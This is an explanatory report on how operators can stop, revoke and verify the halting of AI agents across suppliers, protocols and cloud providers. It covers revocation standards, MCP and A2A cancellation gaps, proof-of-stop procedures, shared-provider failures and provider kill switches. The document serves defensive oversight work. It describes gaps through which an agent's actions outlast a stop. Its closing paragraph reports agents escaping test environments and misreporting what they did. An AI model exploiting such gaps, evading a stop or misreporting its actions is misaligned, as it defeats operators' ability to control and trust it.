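| OAuth token revocation | A program asks the server that issued a token to cancel it | Ask that server whether the token is still valid, or get the news some other way |
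| Shared Signals and CAEP | One company sends another a security notice, for example that a session has ended | Agree to receive notices, match each one to the right account, and act on it |
| Global Token Revocation (a draft) | An identity provider asks another company's service to cancel all the tokens it has issued to a user | Accept the request, find the user's tokens, and be able to cancel them |

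OAuth revocation is the oldest and most limited way to revoke an agent's access. It updates the records of the server that issued the token, so an ordering tool that checks only the token's signature will still accept it.

Shared Signals is a general system for sending security notices between companies, and CAEP (the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile) defines the notices about access. A notice can arrive within seconds, but the standard lets the receiving company choose whether to end the agent's access, ask for a new login or do nothing. The pump firm would need to know how each of its suppliers responds. A supplier that has never set up the connection will not receive the notice.

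The Global Token Revocation draft is more direct because it specifies the required result. It could help with the refresh tokens that Babu worries about, since cancelling them stops an agent from renewing its access. But if the outside service checks its own access tokens only by signature, the agent can still use its current token until it expires. The draft is also written in terms of users, so a firm would need to confirm that the service recognises the agent as a user and can tell it apart from the buyer it works for.

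Fully revoking an agent's access requires cooperation from every company whose tools it uses. If nine suppliers cancel the agent's tokens within seconds and the tenth ignores the revocation message, the agent can still place orders with the tenth. An operator could ask each supplier for a maximum revocation time and test it by sending a harmless request after revoking a token.

### When agents authorise other agents

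An agent often passes part of its job to another agent. Suppose the pump firm's purchasing agent and repair agent both use a price-checking agent, which asks a shipping company's agent for freight costs. If the firm withdraws the purchasing agent's right to use the price checker, the price checker should keep working for the repair agent. If there were no repair agent, the price checker and the shipping agent should both lose their authority.

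Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, turn this into a rule. They draw the agents as a network in which each link is one delegation of authority, starting from a trusted source such as the firm. After the firm withdraws a link *e* from the network *G*, the agents that should lose authority are:

reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

Here reach(*G*) is the set of all agents that have an unbroken chain of authority back to a trusted source, and the backslash means "leaving out". The system lists these agents, removes the withdrawn link, and lists them again. Any agent missing from the new list loses its authority.

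Simpler methods revoke too much or too little. One revokes everything below the withdrawn link, which would stop the price checker from helping the repair agent. Another revokes only what is visible to the firm's own systems, which would leave the shipping company's agent wrongly authorised.

Liu, Yu and Jiang compared the methods on records from 25 test setups built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit for agents. Over 1,960 withdrawals, the method that revokes everything below the link gave the right answer 35.7% of the time. The method that stays within one organisation was right 49% of the time, and missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where authority should have ended in another organisation. VERA's rule was right every time because the researchers used it to define the right answer, so the other two percentages measure how often the simpler methods agree with it. The researchers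 also designed the workloads, so the percentages may not match those in real companies.

Revocation can also miss agents when an operator withdraws several links at once. If the firm cuts off both the purchasing agent and the repair agent, the price checker should lose its authority. But a system that checks each withdrawal separately will count the other link as still supporting the price checker and leave it running. In tests on random networks, checking withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. Operators are most likely to withdraw several links together in an emergency, when a missed agent matters most.

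VERA's rule suits a firm that wants to end one working relationship, but not one that thinks the price checker itself has gone wrong. In that case the firm should withdraw all of the price checker's authority, even though the repair agent will lose its help.

VERA requires substantial work from outside services. Each organisation has to sign the delegations it makes, keep a signed record of those its agents accept, and know the other organisations' keys in advance. The computation is light, though. A service checks the proof when a revocation arrives, not at every tool call, and checking it for a network of 2,000 agents took about half a second. Few identity systems record delegation in this much detail. Okta's tokens can now list a chain of up to five programs that acted for one another, which helps an investigator trace an action but does not revoke anything.

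VERA also does not specify how notice of a revocation reaches each service. For an agent that makes *v* calls a minute, Liu, Yu and Jiang suggest planning for up to *v* × (token lifetime + delivery delay) calls after the revocation. With 5-minute tokens and an assumed 3 minutes for the notice to reach the shipping company, an agent that makes 20 calls a minute could make 160 more calls.

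## What can still happen after a stop command has succeeded?

Suppose the duty manager has stopped the purchasing agent. Its session at the lab has ended, and every service refuses its token. Crates of shaft seals may still arrive next week, because other companies can finish work that the agent started before the stop. In the same way, a signed order that an employee mailed at eleven will still arrive if the firm dismisses the employee and takes back their badge at noon.

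### Work the agent leaves behind

| Left behind | Example at the pump firm | Why it can outlast the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Queued message | An order waiting in a supplier's queue | The supplier's software will process it |
| Scheduled job | A repeat order every Monday | The scheduler runs it under its own identity |
| Delegated task | A lorry that the shipping company's agent is booking | That agent runs at another company |
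| Reservation | 40 crates that a supplier has set aside | The supplier may complete the sale without a new check |
| Token passed on | A pass that lets the price-checking agent read the stock database | Revoking the purchasing agent's own token may leave this one valid |

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, call such things carriers, because they can carry an agent's authority onward after the agent has gone. Their main example would look like this at the pump firm:

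1. At 12:09 the agent reserves 40 crates of seals. It also puts a message in the supplier's queue asking to complete the sale.
2. At 12:10 the manager presses stop, and the lab acknowledges the cancellation.
3. She revokes the agent's token and sees that its process has ended.
4. At 12:13 a program at the supplier picks up the message and sells the firm 40 crates.

The manager saw correctly that the lab had accepted her command, the token no longer worked, and the process had ended. But the message was already in the supplier's queue, and the supplier's program completed the sale under its own login, so nothing checked the agent's token again.

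The supplier could shut down the program that processes the queue, but in Zhu and Wang's example that program also does legitimate work for someone else. At the pump firm, that someone might be the repair agent, whose orders would stop too. VERA's rule would keep the program running for the repair agent, but would not settle what happens to a message the purchasing agent has already sent.

### Why an acknowledged cancellation is not proof

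A tool call in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) can take a long time, for example when the tool prepares a report. The server can then return a task ID and keep working while the agent checks back. If the agent cancels the task, the server must acknowledge the request, but MCP's *Tasks* states that "A server is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task's status may still be "working" after the acknowledgment, and may later change to "completed".

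Under an earlier, experimental version of the rule, the server had to change the status to "cancelled" but only had to try to stop the work, according to Model Context Protocol's *Class CancelMcpTaskRequestParams*. A manager could therefore have seen "cancelled" while the order went ahead. The current rule guarantees less, but the status is more likely to be accurate.

Ordinary tool calls give even less confirmation. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), an agent using a web connection cancels a call by closing the stream that would have carried the answer. The server should then stop, but it may ignore the cancellation if it can't cancel that request. A server that does cancel a request should send no response, so the agent normally receives nothing after a successful stop and may also receive nothing after a failed one.

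Checking whether a server is still working on a cancelled task requires the task's ID. The July 2026 version of MCP dropped the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after the protocol. An agent may also delete all its information about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. If the pump firm has no other copy of the IDs, its manager cannot find out through MCP what the server is still doing. The firm should record task IDs somewhere outside the agent.

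A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque. The purchasing agent gets a task ID and status reports from the shipping company's agent, but cannot see its tools, memory or plan. If the shipping agent has passed the booking to a haulier, the pump firm may never find out.

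The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires an agent to attempt a cancellation when another agent requests one, but warns that "success is not guaranteed". If the task has already finished, the request returns an error. The manager then has to look up how it finished, since "completed" means that the lorry is booked. Google Cloud's *Method*, which documents the company's cancel command for A2A, says only that the caller should expect no more updates about the task if the agent supports cancellation. A lack of updates is poor evidence that the work has stopped, because an agent that is still working might also send none.

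These rules are reasonable because a protocol can't guarantee an instant stop when a remote task may already have passed the point where anyone can undo it. But a server could at least report when it can't stop. In the defence company Anduril's task system, an agent that cannot cancel a task must report the refusal and explain it, according to Anduril's *CancelTask*.

The software that runs the agent can have similar gaps. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that pause and cancel controls in six common agent frameworks did not reliably prevent further actions. It also found that an external gate fixed this where all actions passed through it.

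### How to prove that an agent has stopped

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure for proving that the authority behind an agent can no longer cause a new action. It doesn't require every program to be idle, so the repair agent can keep working. At the pump firm it would go like this:

1. **Retire the authority.** The firm keeps a permanent record of the authority it gave the purchasing agent, with a version number. At 12:10 it retires version 7. Nobody can now issue a token or delegate a task under version 7, but messages and tokens already in circulation may still work.
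2. **Sort the leftover work.** The firm identifies everything that depends on version 7. A job may continue if the repair agent's authority is enough by itself, but only after a fresh check moves the job to that authority. The check cannot widen the job. A job that needs both agents' authority cannot continue this way.
3. **Have every provider refuse version 7 from a marked point.** Each provider puts a mark in its own log. It refuses any action under version 7 after the mark, and gives a receipt for each one it accepted before the mark but after the firm retired the authority. It also gives receipts for accepted actions that were still unfinished at 12:10.
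4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message from one company to another has a unique ID. For each message sent under version 7 and still outstanding at 12:10, the firm needs a final record that the receiver accepted it, refused it or let it expire.
5. **Combine the reports.** Each provider signs a report, and a separate checker answers "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

The provider has to make its check at the last moment when it can still refuse. For the supplier, that is when its program turns the reservation into a sale, not when the message joins the queue. If the supplier sets its mark at 12:12, the program refuses the sale at 12:13. If the program had picked up the message at 12:11, the sale would have gone through and the firm would have a receipt for it. The checker could still answer "stopped", because nothing further can happen under version 7, but the firm would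 own 40 crates of seals, and returning them would be a separate job.

Messages in transit need their own step because two honest reports can miss one. Suppose the ordering tool reports that it has nothing waiting to go out, and then sends an order. The supplier reports an empty inbox just before the order arrives. Both reports were correct when each company made them, yet neither includes the order. Zhu and Wang prevent this by comparing three lists of message IDs:

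*S* = *T* = *R*

*T* is the list of outstanding messages, which the firm freezes when it retires the authority. *S* is the list in the senders' records, and *R* is the list in the final receipts. The IDs have to match one by one, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out if the firm compared only totals.

The checker returns "not stopped" if any report shows that leftover work is still active, even if other reports are missing. If no report shows this but one is missing, out of date or contradictory, it returns "cannot tell". It returns "stopped" only when every report is complete and consistent with the others. Waiting longer does not change "cannot tell" to "stopped" unless new evidence arrives.

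### The tests and their limits

Zhu and Wang built a working version of the procedure and ran 17 test cases, all of which ended as they had specified. In the most informative cases, a program had already scheduled an action before the stop. It acknowledged the cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway:

| What the controller did | Runs | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | Accepted both times |
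| Cancelled the task and retired the authority | 1 | Accepted |
| Cancelled, retired the authority and had the receiving end refuse it | 2 | Refused both times |

The action and the order of events were the same in all five runs, so the outcome depended on whether the receiving end refused the action. It also refused after a restart, and when a program that had opened the records before the stop tried to act on its old copy.

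A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered records of the tests in 44 ways, for example by moving a message to after the stop. They recalculated the digital fingerprints each time so the altered records would look consistent. The checker rejected all 44 altered records.

The providers in this test were labels inside a program, and the actions were harmless entries in a local file. The perfect scores show that the software follows its design in cases its designers chose, but the test did not examine whether a real supplier or cloud company could follow the procedure or would agree to.

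The proof also depends on a complete list of the providers and routes through which the agent's authority could be used. If the pump firm leaves a supplier off the list, the checker may return "stopped" while an order is still pending with that supplier. The providers must also record which authority each piece of work relies on.

### Providers that can never prove a stop

Suppose one small supplier takes orders through a web form. It offers no way to look up or block an order, no final receipt, and no deadline after which an order lapses. After the stop, its queue may be empty or may hold one last order from the agent. The pump firm sees the same thing either way, so any method that returns "stopped" when the queue is empty will also return "stopped", wrongly, when an order is still waiting.

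Zhu and Wang conclude that such a provider can never contribute proof of a stop. The firm can't solve this by improving its own logs, because the missing information is in the provider's system. One such provider is enough to prevent an overall answer of "stopped", however well the others cooperate.

A deadline may be the easiest thing for a supplier to add. If it enforces a rule that unconfirmed orders lapse after 24 hours, the firm at least knows how long the danger lasts, provided that it can trust the supplier's clock and that nothing started by the order continues afterwards. (Token expiry sets a similar limit on an agent's access, but it does not recall an order that a supplier has already accepted.)

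MCP and A2A provide part of the evidence because both let a caller look up a task's status. For an MCP task, Zhu and Wang would also require an account of any work the server has passed on, and a block at the point where the action takes effect. Neither protocol guarantees these, so the firm would have to get them from each supplier separately.

An answer of "cannot tell" is still useful if it names the supplier responsible. The manager can then phone that supplier, or ask the firm's bank to hold payments to it, instead of assuming that the agent's last order was cancelled.

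### When a revocation arrives but nobody enforces it

A stop can also fail when a provider receives a revocation notice but doesn't pass it on to the systems that must refuse the agent. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested this with gateways in front of an agent's tools. Each gateway kept its own copy of the agent's permissions. Liu and colleagues divide a revocation into six stages:

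| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The identity provider has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | A notice is waiting to go out |
| C2 | The receiving service has acknowledged the notice |
| C3 | The receiving service has stored it |
| C4 | Every gateway has begun to refuse the agent and has confirmed this |
| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period |

They count the revocation as complete only if

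Complete(*e*, *W*) = C0(*e*) and, for every gateway *g*, C4(*g*, *e*) and C5(*g*, *e*, *W*)

Here *e* is the permission that the operator withdrew and *W* is the observation period. The formula omits stages C1 to C3 because they show only that the notice is on its way. Liu and colleagues prove that no check based on C0 to C3 alone can reliably establish completion. They use the same kind of argument as for the silent supplier, because those four stages look the same whether or not a gateway later lets an action through.

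The researchers rented 16 AWS servers for their main experiment. Two receiving services each passed revocations on to four gateways. The researchers blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and stored every notice, but the notices did not reach its four gateways. In each of 30 rounds, 112 of 225 calls made after the revocation went through and changed a file or a database. None went through when the connection worked, or after the researchers restored it. A second set of 16 servers gave identical results.

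The failure rate was about 50% because the researchers had assigned 112 of the 225 calls to the gateways they cut off. It measures the damage from this fault, not how often the fault occurs in real systems.

Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that could choose its next step. They revoked its access after its first tool call, in 20 runs with working gateways and 20 with the fault. With working gateways, it made 31 more calls, all refused. With the fault, it made 344 more calls, which caused 145 changes to files and databases. The agent used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and completed few of its tasks, so a stronger agent might behave differently. But it makes sense that the agent made more calls with the fault, since agents often give up when their calls are refused.

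The sender also had no reason to resend the notice, because its records correctly showed that the receiver had acknowledged it. In a related test, a receiver could also collect notices from the sender. This worked for notices still waiting, but could not recover one that the sender already counted as delivered. To catch the fault, the sender would have to keep each notice open until the gateways themselves confirm that they are refusing the agent.

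## Does adding a second provider make the stop more reliable?

One way to guard against a stop failing is to have a second one. The pump firm's duty manager normally stops the agent from the admin console, but she could also sign in at the lab's own website and interrupt the session there. The second stop helps only if it works when the first doesn't, so its value depends on what the two have in common. Even if they have different brand names, both may depend on the same company's machines, because a few companies host many services.

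### How concentrated the market is

Three companies took 61% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group estimates cited in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026): AWS with 26%, Microsoft with 19% and Google with 16%. They held 61%, 62% and 63% in the third quarters of 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Google has gained on AWS since then, but the three companies' combined share has hardly moved.

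The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a common measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squares of all the companies' shares. It also equals the chance that two randomly chosen dollars went to the same company. The published cloud shares give an index of about 0.14, so two providers that each picked a cloud in proportion to these shares would pick the same one about one time in seven. With six providers, as at the pump firm, at least two would share a cloud about 86% of the time. Real companies don't choose at random, so these figures only illustrate how easily providers can end up on the same cloud.

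Synergy's ranking doesn't give separate shares for CDNs or identity providers. For CDNs, researchers have counted websites and tool servers instead. Neither count covers the identity providers that firms use for their own staff and agents, which are hard to observe from outside.

Website owners faced the problem of hidden dependence before agent operators did. In 2016 an attack disrupted Dyn, a company that handled DNS lookups for sites such as Twitter and Netflix. Pinterest became unreachable too, because its CDN, Fastly, used Dyn. Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal (2020), in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services*, examined the 100,000 most popular websites for such dependencies. They found that 89% of the sites relied on an outside company for DNS, a CDN or certificate checks and had no alternative if that company failed.

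Indirect links meant that some small companies could affect many sites. Only 1% of the sites depended directly on the DNS company DNSMadeEasy, but DigiCert, the largest issuer of website certificates, also depended on it. Including these indirect links, DNSMadeEasy could affect 25% of the sites. Kashaf and colleagues also found that critical dependence had risen slightly since 2016, despite the publicity around Dyn. They could detect only links visible from outside, so their figures would not include, for example, a site's reliance on a cloud company's permission system.

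A smaller study looked at MCP servers, which provide tools to agents. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to connect to 179 servers from two public directories and reached 76. Of these, 65 (85.5%) had addresses on Cloudflare's network. The resulting concentration index is 0.736, almost three times the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

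The sample exaggerates the concentration. One hosting platform, Smithery, supplied 56 of the 76 servers, all under a single web domain. If all 56 were on Cloudflare, as the shared domain suggests, only 9 of the other 20 were. The index for those 20 alone would be about 0.28, just above the threshold of 0.25. The sample also dates from June 2025, and *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a count of more than 21,000 public MCP servers by May 2026. A Cloudflare address shows only that Cloudflare receives the traffic. The server may be hosted elsewhere, though a Cloudflare failure could still cut it off.

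### What a second stop is worth

The manager's usual stop needs five providers, and her browser also needs DNS to find the console. Suppose each of these six services is up 99.9% of the time and they fail independently. All six are then up at once 0.999⁶ ≈ 99.4% of the time. The stop is unavailable about 0.6% of the time, or 52 hours a year, while each service alone is down for less than nine hours.

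An availability of 99.9% may be too high for a lab. Anthropic reported that the API for its Claude models was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April 2026, according to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026). If the lab were available that often, the manager's stop would be unavailable for about 127 hours a year. The added hours are less dangerous than the others because the agent also runs at the lab and will often be down at the same time.

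Suppose the manager can also stop the agent by signing in at the lab's website. This second stop avoids the CDN and the cloud company, but both stops still depend on the office suite for the alert, the identity provider for sign-in, DNS to find the site and the lab to apply the interrupt. If each is up 99.9% of the time, at least one of those four is down for 35 hours a year, and both stops fail during those hours. Adding the second stop removes only about a third of the original 52 hours.

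Reliability engineers call one fault that disables several supposedly separate safeguards a common-cause failure. If two stops each fail a fraction *p* of the time, and a share *β* of those failures has a cause common to both, they fail together for about

*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)²

of the time. The first part is the shared failures, and the second is the chance that separate failures happen to coincide. With *p* at 1%:

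| Stops | Share of failures with a common cause | Time with no working stop | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | – | 1% | 88 |
| Two | None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| Two | A tenth | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| Two | A fifth | 0.21% | 18.1 |
| Three | A fifth, common to all three | 0.20% | 17.5 |

If a fifth of failures share a cause, a second stop cuts the dangerous hours from 88 to 18, but 18 is about twenty times as many as the firm would expect if it assumed the stops failed independently. A third stop with the same weakness would remove only about another half hour. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would remove much more.

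Nobody seems to have measured *β* for stop commands. The closest evidence is on outages at AI companies. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) compiles 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and infrastructure companies from January 2025 to October 2026. Of the model companies' disruptions that lasted between an hour and a day and had a stated cause, 27% came from a cloud company that the model company relied on. Such a fault disables both of a firm's stops only if both depend on that cloud company, so 27% is not an estimate of *β*, but it makes a *β* of one fifth look plausible. The figure may be unrepresentative, because 95% of the companies' status reports gave no cause.

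### How separate providers come to fail together

One provider may be built on another. Railway is a hosting company that developers commonly use for MCP servers, according to *Exposed by Design*. It runs customers' programs on its own machines, on AWS and on Google Cloud. On 19 May 2026, an automated system at Google Cloud wrongly suspended Railway's account. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in Railway's *Incident Report: May 19, 2026*, explain that programs on AWS and on Railway's own machines kept running. But Railway's servers looked up each program's location through a control plane at Google Cloud. They had stored recent answers, and as these expired, customers' programs became unreachable in every region.

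Google restored access to the account within about ten minutes, but Railway had to recover disks, machines and networking separately, and its dashboard was unavailable for more than four and a half hours. Railway had tested its control plane against the loss of several machines, but the suspension took away every machine in the account at once.

If an agent had been running on one of Railway's own machines that evening, its owner could not have reached it or used the dashboard to switch it off. Khanduri and De Arkland do not say whether programs could still make outgoing connections. If so, the agent might have gone on calling its tools. Customers could not access their database backups either, according to InfoQ (2026), so the owner could not have used them to check what the agent had changed.

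In another example, a Google Cloud failure in June 2025 broke Cloudflare's logins. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies the failure affected. A firm with its model at OpenAI and its console behind Cloudflare would have had trouble with both providers, even if it had never bought anything from Google.

Two providers can also depend on the same smaller service:

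- **Login.** As Railway recovered, GitHub limited the flood of login requests, which locked some customers out for longer. Someone who signs in to two dashboards with one GitHub account could lose both.
- **Certificates.** In 2016 a certificate company, GlobalSign, mistakenly marked valid certificates as revoked. Browsers refused to open sites that used them, and the problem lasted more than a week because computers had stored the wrong answers. Two consoles with certificates from one company could fail like this together.
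- **Software.** Two gateways from different sellers may both contain the same open-source library. A bad release, like those of LiteLLM in March 2026, could then reach both.

A firm's own staff can also be the common cause. If one team manages two identity providers from a single staff list, deleting the wrong group could lock the duty manager out of both. The providers' status pages would not show the mistake, because both providers would be working normally.

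The people who would repair a fault may also rely on AI. Wu compared AI outages with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade. An eight-hour disruption at OpenAI or Anthropic cut the number of operators releasing new trading programs that day by about a third, while programs already in use kept trading at almost their normal rate. By analogy, the pump firm's engineers might be slower to write an emergency block if they relied on an AI coding tool and it was down.

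Switching to a backup can also cause a failure. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* warns that when one AI service fails, automatic retries and switching can overload the remaining one. The backup may then fail because so many other customers chose it too.

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on 3 September 2026. The problems at Anthropic and at SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which makes Grok, began within about seven minutes of each other, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed infrastructure problems. SpaceXAI blamed its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. No company has said the incidents were linked.

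Some overlap is likely by chance. In Wu's registry, OpenAI and Anthropic each had some disruption to their developer services, often a partial one, in about 5% of hours. If the disruptions were unrelated, the two companies' would overlap for about 25 hours a year. An overlap between three companies is rarer, but we can't tell from it whether the disruptions share a cause unless the companies report what caused them.

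### The case for one large provider

If two ordinary stops share a fifth of their failures, the firm has no working stop 0.2% of the time. A single stop that failed 0.2% of the time would be just as reliable, and the firm would have only one supplier to pay, configure and monitor. A large provider may be able to offer such a stop because it can spread the cost of spare data centres and a full-time security team over many customers.

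Some evidence suggests that a shared platform can improve security. Sohail found that 53 of the 56 MCP servers on Smithery required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 elsewhere. None of the Smithery servers let a stranger list its tools, but seven of the 20 others did. Smithery puts a login in front of every server it hosts, so developers don't have to remember to add one. The study cannot prove that this caused the difference, because careful developers may prefer Smithery. The logins also prevented outsiders from scanning the tools for hidden malicious instructions.

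The benefit comes from that setting, though, not from size alone. According to *Exposed by Design*, several widely used hosting platforms, including Vercel and Railway, give an MCP server a public address without requiring any login.

Well-known providers also differ greatly in reliability. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* describes a study of Americans' fault reports to the website Downdetector. The study counted the days on which a service had more than ten times as many reports as on its median day over the whole period. Four leading AI apps had a combined 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51 and ChatGPT had 2. Fast growth in users probably inflated Claude's count, because the median included days when it had fewer users. Still, a firm may gain more reliability by choosing its provider well than by adding a second.

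The argument for large providers is weaker on security, because one flaw can expose all their customers. Microsoft has far more security staff than the pump firm could employ, but the 2025 Entra ID flaw could have given an attacker control of almost every customer's tenant.

Sharing a provider also affects people who deal with many firms differently from how it affects any one firm. Suppose 10,000 firms are each unable to stop their agents 1% of the time. If they all use separate providers, about 100 of them are locked out at any moment. If they all use the same one, usually none are, but for about 88 hours a year all 10,000 are locked out together. Each firm has the same risk in both cases and would sensibly choose the shared provider if it were slightly more reliable. But a supplier might prefer that they use separate providers, because a shared outage could force it to cancel unwanted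 orders from all of them at once. Financial supervisors have similar worries about banks relying on the same cloud companies.

### When a second provider adds a second way in

A second provider for the manager's controls makes the stop more reliable because it gives her another way to stop the agent. If the agent itself has a second provider, the stop becomes less reliable because she has to cut it off at both. For example, if the agent can get tokens from two identity providers and each attempt to cut it off fails 1% of the time, at least one attempt fails about 2% of the time.

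A second provider also makes a breach more likely, because an intruder can choose the weaker of the two. If each has a 1% chance a year of a serious breach, the firm's chance of suffering at least one is about 2%.

| Second provider | Effect on the stop | What an intruder there could do |
|---|---|---|
| Text messages as another alert channel | Helps when the office suite fails | Suppress or fake those alerts |
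| Another CDN for the console | Helps when the first CDN fails, if DNS still works | Read the manager's login token and alter her commands |
| Another identity provider for managers | Helps when the first fails, if the console accepts both | Sign in as a manager |
| Another identity provider for the agent | Harder, because she must cut off both | Act as the agent |
| Another lab as a backup for the agent | Harder, because the agent may move there | Give the agent instructions |

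Many firms want their software to switch labs automatically when one stops responding. If the manager interrupts the agent at the first lab, badly designed software could treat this as an outage and restart the job at the backup lab. To prevent this, the firm would have to record the stop somewhere the software checks before it switches.

Each addition also brings more keys to protect and another list of permissions to keep up to date. When a manager leaves the firm, somebody has to remove her account from both identity providers. The backup is easier to forget because nobody uses it day to day.

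A second provider is therefore most useful when it serves the people in charge, has few hidden links to the first, and can do little harm if someone breaks into it. Text messages meet the last condition fairly well, but a second identity provider for managers does not. The firm has to weigh the hours of lockout this provider would prevent against the chance of a break-in.

### Changing the agent's provider without losing control

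A firm may still want to change labs, for a better model or a lower price. Majid (2026), in *HGC*, proposes the Host Governance Contract, a set of rules for doing this without losing control of the agent. The rules separate the runtime from the host. The runtime, which usually comes from the provider, plans the agent's work but can only propose actions. The firm controls the host, which holds the credentials, allows or blocks each proposed action, sends the allowed ones and keeps the record.

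Majid's main example is a purchase, which at the pump firm would go like this:

1. The first lab's runtime prepares an order for seals, and the manager approves it.
2. The runtime changes the delivery address. The approval covered only the original order, so the host requires a new one.
3. The host sends the approved order, but the connection fails before a reply arrives. The host records the result as unknown and blocks any order that might duplicate it.
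4. The firm switches to another lab. Before the new runtime can act, the host blocks the old one from sending anything more.
5. The new runtime proposes the same purchase under a new number, and the host holds it.
6. The host looks in the purchasing system, finds the first order and drops the duplicate.

Without the host's record, the new runtime would have no sign that the first order might have gone through. The fourth step also matters for stopping the agent, because without it the firm could have two agents buying seals and think it had one.

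Approvals can't safely be copied unchanged from one product to another, because an approval covers different things in each. In DeepSeek Harness, a tool for running agents, an approval covers one tool call. OpenAI's Codex can also approve a whole category of commands for a session. Amazon's agent gateway has a mode that logs the actions its policy would forbid without blocking them. If the firm copied an "approved" mark from one product to another, permission for one order could become permission for a day of orders.

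Majid sets six conditions for a safe change of runtime. Operations must keep their meaning, and the agent's authority must not grow. A permission to send that the host has already used must not become usable again. The records must still show who decided what, and an unknown result must remain unknown until there is evidence. Unfinished work and the block on the old runtime must both carry over.

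Nobody has yet reported building or measuring the HGC design. Majid proposes 13 tests for it and argues that its rules hold if every governed action passes through the host, nobody can secretly alter the host's records, and those records survive a crash. The first assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a runtime with its own supplier password could bypass the host, just as it could bypass Okta's gateway. HGC also can't recall an order already on its way. After an unknown result, it blocks all governed actions in that run of work by default, so one lost reply could delay unrelated purchases.

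Both labs' agents would now depend on the host. If it failed, neither agent could place an order, and the pump firm's seals would arrive late. If an intruder took over the host, switching labs would not help, because the new agent would get its permissions from the same compromised system.

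## Can providers stop an agent themselves, and should they?

Providers have their own kill switches and can use them whether or not the operator agrees. Suppose the purchasing agent starts flooding a supplier with orders on a Sunday, when nobody at the pump firm is at work. The lab could end the agent's session without waiting for the duty manager, and the cloud company could switch off the ordering tool.

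### What each provider can cut off

| Provider | Narrowest cut | Widest cut | What it sees of the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab that hosts the loop | One session | The firm's account, or a model for all customers | Instructions, model answers and tool calls |
| Lab that only supplies the model | One access key | The same | Calls to the model, but no actions |
| Cloud company | One server or permission | The firm's account, including the admin console | Which services the agent uses, and how much |
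| Identity provider | The agent's own identity, if it has one | Every login at the firm | Logins and token requests |
| Tunnel company | One tunnel | The firm's account | Addresses, timing and volume, if it cannot decrypt the traffic |
| CDN | One site | The firm's account | Whatever passes through the sites it serves |

The lab is in the best position to stop only the purchasing agent, because it can read the session, see that the agent is ordering seals by the crate, and end that session while the firm's other agents keep running. But the lab may not know that the order is a mistake, because a firm that has just won a large contract would also order by the crate.

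The other providers know less about what they are stopping. An identity provider can disable a single agent, but its records show only that the agent logged in. The tunnel company could stop the stock checks but not the orders.

### What the model companies have documented

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict a model while it runs. One is an off-switch with four parts: slowing a customer's access, suspending a customer, retiring a model, and shutting down the whole platform in a catastrophe. Ansari also compared what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS document about controlling models in use.

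| Company | What Ansari found for the off-switch |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Steps from throttling to suspension to termination, which its Safeguards Team applies |
| OpenAI | Advance notice before it retires a model |
| AWS | Its standard notice and migration help when it retires a service |
| Google | Standard retirement procedures, plus rules on consent and revocation for certain powerful models |

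Only Anthropic's entry describes the steps that would matter on that Sunday. Advance notice helps customers who have to rebuild their software, but it does not stop an agent that is placing bad orders now. Ansari cites no company's procedure for shutting down a whole platform. The entry also omits how quickly a suspension takes effect and what happens to an agent's unfinished work.

A provider can have the power to stop an agent without having a written procedure for doing so. OpenAI's terms, for example, also let it suspend customers. But an operator may find little in writing about when a provider will act and how fast. Ansari used documents from May 2026, so the companies may have added procedures since.

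Throttling may also do less than it seems. The lowest limit that Ansari gives for Anthropic's customers is 50 model requests a minute. If the purchasing agent makes one request for each of its 20 tool calls a minute, it could work at full speed under that limit. (Anthropic sets separate limits for the agents it hosts.)

Ansari rates the off-switch as deployable today, which means only that a major provider already sells the technology behind it. He rates 17 of the 20 measures, including the off-switch, as inadequate against a state that runs its own AI service, and the other three as only partly effective. Ansari assigned these ratings alone, though a second rater checked the readiness ratings for seven measures and agreed exactly on five.

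### A switch in separate hardware

A provider's off switch can also be inside the machine that runs the agent. In September 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA announced Sentry, security software that runs on its own processor in the server. NVIDIA's launch post (2026) cites recent cases in which AI labs' agents broke out of their test environments and some misreported what they had done. An operator therefore needs a monitor that the agent cannot alter and that does not depend on the agent's reports.

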